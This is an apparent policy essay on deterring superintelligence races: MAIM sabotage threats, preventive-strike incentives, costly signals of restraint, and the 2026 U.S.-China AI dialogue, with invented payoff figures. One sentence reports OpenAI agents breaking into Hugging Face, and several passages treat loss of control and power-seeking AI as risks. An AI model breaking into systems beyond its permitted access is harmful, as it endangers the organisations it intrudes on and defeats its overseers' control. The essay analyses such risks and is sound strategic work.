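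A slower recursion isn't always better for MAIM, though. Delaney points out that if progress is slow enough, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, so its rivals have no reason to attack. If progress is too fast, they notice too late. Deterrence is most likely to work when a recursion takes months to years, and even then it depends on rivals being able to see into each other's projects, which is already difficult.

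### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A state considering sabotage has to think about how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of such a strike. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Firing missiles at a data centre to stop model training, which is currently a normal commercial activity, would also shock most of the world.

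Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. MAIM stops a project before it is complete, whereas MAD punishes an attack after it has happened, so MAIM doesn't need guaranteed retaliation. It doesn't need attribution either, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. They also point out that security at most laboratories is lax and that the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. They expect public opinion to change once governments understand the danger, much as it did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

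This argument deals with attribution better than with escalation. Even if MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, a government considering sabotage still has to fear it from the target. Acting secretly could reduce that danger, but secret sabotage is a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early interventions to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a government whose training run failed for no obvious reason might blame its own engineers. Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the contrast with MAD. He credits the nuclear peace to each side's inability to win by striking first, and thinks MAIM would make first strikes a permanent policy.

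Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. But preparations only give a president or party leader the option to attack. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM can slow development peacefully only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and cites a warning from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

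Delaney's rough estimate is that there is about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. He multiplies his 70 percent estimate that China would fear for its survival by a 60 percent chance that it would then set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage, and by a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. He treats the three judgements as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. His estimate is for a follower threatening the leader, and the probability could be very different if the leader threatened a follower.

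### Whether stopping is better than being attacked

Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is "essentially the same" loss as it would suffer in a successful attack. In the example above, holding back would then be worth 10, the same as being attacked, so racing would be worth trying if the state had any chance of avoiding an attack. Abecassis also argues that sabotage wouldn't hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

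Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that raced whatever the consequences. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods would steer it towards safer ones. They also doubt that any state would race so recklessly if it expected such resistance. Slowing and steering a rival is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence, and it works only if the need for protection takes more away from the rival's research than the extra effort provoked by the threat adds.

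A better reply is that MAIM is mutual. A state that halts alone loses its programme and may be at the mercy of the state that didn't halt. If every state halts, each keeps its place in the balance of power and can still use and sell ordinary AI. The objection by Rehman and colleagues is therefore much stronger against a leader that tells others to stop while it carries on.

Mazarr identifies a further incentive to hurry. A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to block the attack altogether, so the threat could favor the fastest developer. He also quotes his and his colleagues' warning that rivals would watch each other with something close to paranoia, resulting in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

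Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could start a conflict, but they attribute the danger to superintelligence itself. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM gives states ways to manage a fear they would have anyway. This is a fair reply if the fear already exists, but Mazarr thinks that for now it mostly doesn't, because American officials expect to stay ahead and Chinese experts don't expect a serious strategic disadvantage soon. If he is right, a declared threat could create some of the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

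### Hardened projects and missile strikes

*Against racing to AGI* considers what happens if AI-assisted defences and better physical security make sabotage nearly impossible. The lower steps of the escalation ladder would no longer work, so deterrence would rest on missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government might risk nuclear war by firing at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training its rival's most advanced system.

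Hendrycks and Khoja give a partial answer in their essay. They think today's projects are far too exposed for this to happen soon, and that protecting them would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind. MAIM would also include an understanding that states won't harden their projects. They argue that a rival that did so anyway and refused to negotiate would have confirmed its "belligerent intentions".

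That last step has the same flaw as Connally and Acheson's reasoning in 1949, because a state that only wanted to survive might harden its data centres too. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that no first strike against it could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller also propose deterring conflict through resilience, without trying to slow anyone's progress. If the United States took this advice and refused to discuss it, it would fail Hendrycks and Khoja's test of peaceful intent.

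In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a dangerous model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. Commercial pressure could push security above this range, because companies also want to keep out thieves and competitors. For a world that relies on threats of sabotage, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, the risk of losing control as middling, and the risk of misuse as low. They would prefer an international agreement to build the means of halting AI development, which they rate as having a low risk of war.

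Even a successful standoff would end once better chips and algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that the time gained could go into alignment research. But a state that relied on AI to police its rivals might want systems that are good at seeking power, and such systems could be harder to control. The paper reaches no verdict on the net effect. Delaney argues that the answer depends on what one fears most. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of escalation, while someone who expects a nuclear war to ruin humanity's long-term future may not.

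### Why a threatened rival may strike first

If deterrence fails, the follower could strike first instead of hiding or racing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that pursuing a decisive weapon can tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They recall two attacks that were considered but never took place. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

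A state that fears an attack does better by striking first when:

chance of being attacked × loss from the attack > cost of striking

If the loss is 100 and the cost of striking is 40, the threshold is 40 percent. In the earlier updating example, a threat raised the follower's estimate from 20 percent to 43 percent. That follower would wait before the threat and strike after it. A follower whose estimate rose from 5 percent to 14 percent would still wait.

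The calculation assumes that striking first removes the danger completely. If a strike had only a 60 percent chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would rise to 67 percent. If the likely retaliation pushed the cost of striking above 100, even certainty of an attack would not justify striking. Such retaliation is the main reason to expect restraint between nuclear powers. But fear of superintelligence could raise the expected loss too. A government that expected to lose its independence for good might put the loss at 300, and a strike that cost 120 would then have the same 40 percent threshold as before.

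A follower may also have the milder option of hiding its project. Suppose hiding means a loss of 10 and halves the chance of an attack, while being attacked still means a loss of 100 and striking first a loss of 40. The follower should then do nothing if it puts the chance of an attack below 20 percent, hide if it puts it between 20 and 60, and strike only above 60. The threat that raised its estimate to 43 percent would lead it to hide rather than strike. Secrecy alarms the leader, but it can keep a frightened follower from striking. MAIM's rule against fortifying data centres would remove a similar option, so it would be safest once inspections had already lowered the follower's fear.

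The leader makes the same calculation, and each side's fear increases the other's. Suppose either side would lose 100 if the other struck first. Each may be determined to strike whatever happens. If it isn't, it strikes only out of fear, and striking would lose it an amount that it alone knows and that is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 120. When each side has a 10 percent chance of being determined, neither strikes out of fear, because striking would lose it at least 20 and save it only 10 on average. Each side's chance of striking is therefore 10 percent. When the chance of being determined is 25 percent, a side that isn't determined may also strike out of fear. That possibility frightens the other side further, and each side's chance of striking settles at 40 percent. A threat that makes a leader look moderately more aggressive could therefore make war much more likely.

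### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) take a political approach in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They build a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war, apply it to three scenarios of AGI development, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

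The probability could be low because a government would have to believe five things at once: that AGI was close, that it would transform the balance of power, that an attack would delay the rival for long enough to matter, that the retaliation would be bearable, and that no milder response would work. If the government had a 60 percent chance of holding each belief, and the beliefs were independent, it would hold all five only about 8 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because leaders who are convinced that AGI is near may also be readier to believe that it will transform the balance of power.

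MAIM also requires governments to believe in AGI's power. The newsletter Import AI wrote that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI", and saw a dilemma for anyone who briefs policymakers. Governments that dismiss superintelligence won't threaten each other over it or take such threats seriously, while those that understand it may be easier to deter but also have more reason to attack. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether the greatest danger is the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself.

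Burdette and Demelash also judge a preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. This may be because a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on an uncertain forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what its system can do and might use it to limit retaliation. A follower that accepts this view would expect the greatest danger after the leader has built AGI, and would want its own AGI or a reliable defence before then. A leader that has already spoken of suppressing rivals would have particular trouble persuading the follower to wait.

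## Restraint and reassurance

A leader that wants to protect itself without provoking a follower has to decide what to say about striking first. It can declare that it is ready to strike, say nothing, threaten to strike only if a follower crosses one stated line, or bind itself not to strike at all. The likely effects depend on whether the follower is driven mainly by fear or by ambition.

| The leader's choice | A follower that mainly fears attack | A follower that mainly wants to get ahead |
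|---|---|---|
| Declare readiness to strike | Hides, and hurries if it can | May hold back, if holding back looks safe |
| Keep the option silent | Guesses from the leader's capability | Carries on, since nothing warns it off |
| Threaten on one narrow condition | Stays behind the line, if it trusts the leader to respect it | Stops at the line or crosses it in secret |
| Promise not to strike | Has less reason to hide or hurry | Carries on, and may speed up |

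In the earlier example of a coercive threat, a follower valued racing at 80, holding back at 60 and being attacked at 10. A broad threat gave it a 50 percent chance of being attacked if it raced and a 30 percent chance if it held back, so both choices were worth 45. A narrow threat that cut the chance of attack to 5 percent if it held back would make holding back worth 57.5, and the follower would comply. If the leader promised never to strike, this follower would race.

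Another follower might dislike racing and value it at only 50, but expect the leader to dominate it if it holds back, which it values at 20. Under the broad threat, racing is worth 30 to this follower and holding back is worth 17, so it races. A promise not to bomb its data centres raises these values to 50 and 20, and it still races. It would hold back only if the leader also convinced it that the leader wouldn't dominate it later. A leader may therefore need to make two promises, one about attacks on AI projects today and one about how it would use its power afterwards.

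### Promises that cost something

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the later promise. It considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them. Because words alone are not convincing, it examines four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the leader bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the leader does.

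| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Researchers' time spent on making AI systems follow written rules that include respect for sovereignty |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research year after year |
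| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Keeping AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them |

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of restraint. Mobilising troops can show that a state is determined, because a state that didn't care much wouldn't pay for it. But an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, since it hopes to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore take on any cost that a restrained leader would. The research example is also weak because developers want AI systems to follow their rules anyway.

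A public vow ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for breaking its word. American voters may not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it, and other countries may have no means of doing so once the United States is dominant. Chips abroad don't depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could go on using them remotely, and if it attacked a rival, the host country could destroy them. But a stake that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. (One of the paper's more speculative answers is to pledge things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.)

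Some of the paper's nearer-term proposals bear on preemption. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a quick attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, which currently let a president tell only a few congressional leaders, or delay telling anyone. A follower that fears sabotage more than invasion might care more about this than about a vow of restraint. But it might also take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

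### A promise worked through

The paper's appendices model these signals as games between two states. In the game about tying hands, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive, but only A knows which. A makes a promise and will lose *m* if it breaks it. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Using it is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and B would lose *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*.

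The solution starts from the last move. Let *c* be 30, *V*<sub>B</sub> 100 and *V*<sub>D</sub> 80 (invented figures). An aggressive A gets 80 − *m* by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise if *m* is at least 80. B can work this out, and if *m* is that large it has no reason to start a war. Since B would attack an A that promised nothing, both kinds of A make the promise. The condition for peace is:

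*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*

B never learns whether A is aggressive or restrained, because A makes the same promise either way. The promise keeps the peace only by making aggression unprofitable. If breaking it reduced A's payoff by just 20, an aggressive A would gain 60 by doing so. B would then compare the 30 it would lose from war with 100 times the chance that A is aggressive, and would wait only if it put that chance at 30 percent or less.

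The same ratio appears when the paper lets A's intentions change. If a restrained A has a chance *p* of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage, B waits only if:

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

If each change of government brought a 10 percent chance of a lasting turn to aggression, the total chance would be 27 percent after three changes and 34 percent after four. With the figures above, B would trust A through three changes of government but not four.

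This second formula assumes that the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. A penalty of 80 or more would restrain such a government whenever it took office, unless the prize had grown by then. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats shifting power and shifting intentions as complementary problems, one about the size of the penalty and the other about the stability of the leader's aims. In its model, though, the size of the penalty matters more, because a large enough penalty deals with both problems.

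The paper argues that a rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain, and an example shows why. Suppose B would lose 300 if A gained a decisive advantage and abused it, so that B waits only if it puts the chance of this at 10 percent or less. If B sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that A would then get it, and a 40 percent chance that A would then abuse it, the overall chance is 12 percent and B goes to war. If A's promises lower the last figure to 30 percent, the overall chance is 9 percent and B waits. The reassurance also needn't last forever if B expects to catch up eventually.

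### Removing the option to attack

A leader might go further and make an attack impossible, with what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or that refuse their operators' requests to help attack another country. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to check that the systems they know about have these limits and that no secret systems exist. An AI system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people use to make weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

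The paper's other proposals build the limits into the weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy would have a reason to disguise a real one. A weapon that switches itself off inside a rival's borders would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. A third mechanism would automatically lock or destroy some of the leader's own important assets if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint of a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

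None of this would protect a follower's data centres from the missiles and bombers the United States already has. According to the paper, active shields would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal before rivals felt safe, and the United States is very unlikely to agree to such mechanisms today.

It might be easier to make military AI recognisable. In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. In Jervis's terms, the standards would help observers tell offensive postures from defensive ones. But they would do little about a civilian system that could do military work on request.

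### Resilience instead of threats

A leader that could survive a rival's advanced AI would have less reason to stop it. In nuclear strategy, a country can ride out an attack if enough of its forces survive to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration for their AGI Rideout strategy from the developments that stabilised the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled forces as these evolve. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many choices open as possible for later, rather than to win the race.

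A leader is less likely to abandon resilience than a promise when governments change, because it wants resilience for its own sake. But resilience can also alarm a follower, because a country that can absorb retaliation can attack more safely, and a system that can defend against a rival's AI-enabled forces might also disarm them in an attack.

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy combines resilience with a formal pledge by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington would also make non-preemption its official doctrine. Mazarr doubts that the two countries trust each other enough for the pledge to work alone, but thinks they could build on it, for example by cooperating against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively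 behind, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks. He expects the real danger to come from serious but separate incidents of this kind, which strikes on a rival's data centres would not prevent.

Parts of this strategy conflict. Better intelligence would also make a follower's projects easier to attack, which would weaken the pledge not to bomb them. If the follower fears domination more than bombing, the pledge will do little to reassure it while the leader's advantage keeps growing. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, since a follower that shares this view has less reason to fear sudden domination.

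### Sharing safety research

A leader can also make a follower's project less dangerous by helping it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with other countries. A misaligned system built in China could harm Americans as much as one built in California, so an American method for preventing misalignment protects Americans better if Chinese developers use it too.

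The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks. The United States stood to gain from Soviet locks because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. In 2007, however, the New York Times reported that the Clinton administration had refused to share the technology with China in the 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons.

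*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that these locks control whether an individual can fire a weapon, not whether a country's military can. Alignment research has the same limit. It could prevent an accident in a follower's laboratory, but it would also help the follower's government get what it wanted from its AI.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because a method that makes AI follow instructions, unlike a lock on a bomb, also makes the technology more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and later made chatbots commercially successful.

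Suppose a leader has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. The winning system would cause a disaster with 5 percent probability if it were the leader's and 20 percent if it were the follower's. Sharing research halves the follower's risk but raises its chance of finishing first from 20 percent to 25. The overall risk of disaster falls from 8 percent to about 6.3, but the leader gains only if its enmity, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, is below about 0.27. If the research raised the follower's chance of winning only to 21 percent, the leader would gain at any enmity below about 0.67. A wary leader should therefore start with research that does little to speed up a rival, such as tests for dangerous behaviour and reports of accidents, and be slower to share training methods.

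### The U.S.-China dialogue

In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day, but its text used "AI" where the American text used "SI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so Washington would have to clarify the term if it ever wanted to set a limit at superintelligence in the stricter sense.

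The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

An incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have blamed the American government. A prompt warning through the channel would have given Beijing another explanation, though Chinese officials might not have believed it.

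Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. The two countries expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A wary leader can share this kind of safety research with the least risk. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November.

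Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought some minimal safeguards would be a good thing but they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

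This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

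None of these announcements includes a promise not to attack AI projects. A missile strike on a data centre would not violate the Shenzhen understanding as long as a person ordered it. The American position was also mixed. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

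This is mostly what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls cheap talk, which is easy to say and easy to abandon. But the paper also gives reasons to keep talking. Governments need somewhere to negotiate commitments that are harder to make or abandon, and regular meetings let each side check whether the other's intentions have changed.

### Whether restraint helps a follower catch up

A leader that promises not to strike hasn't promised to slow down, though critics can object that restraint gives a follower time to close the gap. In the earlier lead calculation, a threat cut a six-month lead to 3.4 months when the follower responded mostly with extra effort, and lengthened it to 8 when the follower lost more speed by hiding. A leader that made no threat would keep its six months, which is 2.6 months more than it would have after threatening the first follower and two months less than after threatening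 the second. Restraint also gives up whatever a real attack would have gained. If the leader had a 10 percent chance of striking, and a strike would have delayed the follower by a year, the leader gives up another 1.2 months on average.

The objection is stronger when reassurance comes after a threat. Take the follower whose extra funding raised its speed by 20 percent while hiding slowed it by 25 percent. If it stops hiding but keeps the funding, it will finish after 15 months instead of 20, and the leader's lead will fall from 8 months to 3. The leader could at least estimate the follower's finishing time more accurately. Suppose the standard deviation of that estimate falls from four months to one and, as before, the leader wants to be 90 percent sure of finishing first. It could then spend 1.7 months on safety, compared with 2.9 while the follower was hiding. If it had reassured the follower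 at the start and never made the threat, it could have spent 4.7 months.

Chip exports may already show the same effect. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, which it is now allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own chips. He also thought China was probably many years behind, but he has reason to play down Chinese progress. If he is right about the orders, loosening export controls hasn't ended China's drive for self-sufficiency, though that drive began before the controls did.

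A second objection is that an ambitious rival will see restraint as weakness. *Demonstrating Restraint* answers that restraint would serve the United States' own interest, since a preventive war with a near-equal would be very damaging even if the United States won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have designed them to win a war. The argument is a good answer if the rival is frightened, but it doesn't help much against one that would have raced anyway.

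Unlike a sale of advanced chips, a promise not to bomb data centres gives China no new means of building AI. But it might encourage China to ask for more, and the paper leaves open how a country that has learned to make binding commitments can refuse unreasonable demands.

A leader could pledge not to strike any project that stayed behind a stated line, while keeping the right to act against one that crossed it. The ambitious follower in the example at the start of this section would still comply as long as its chance of being attacked while holding back stayed below 30 percent, so the leader could make some mistakes. For the frightened follower, the leader would also have to promise not to dominate it later. Both sides would have to know where the line was, but the two presidents left Shenzhen without discussing definitions.
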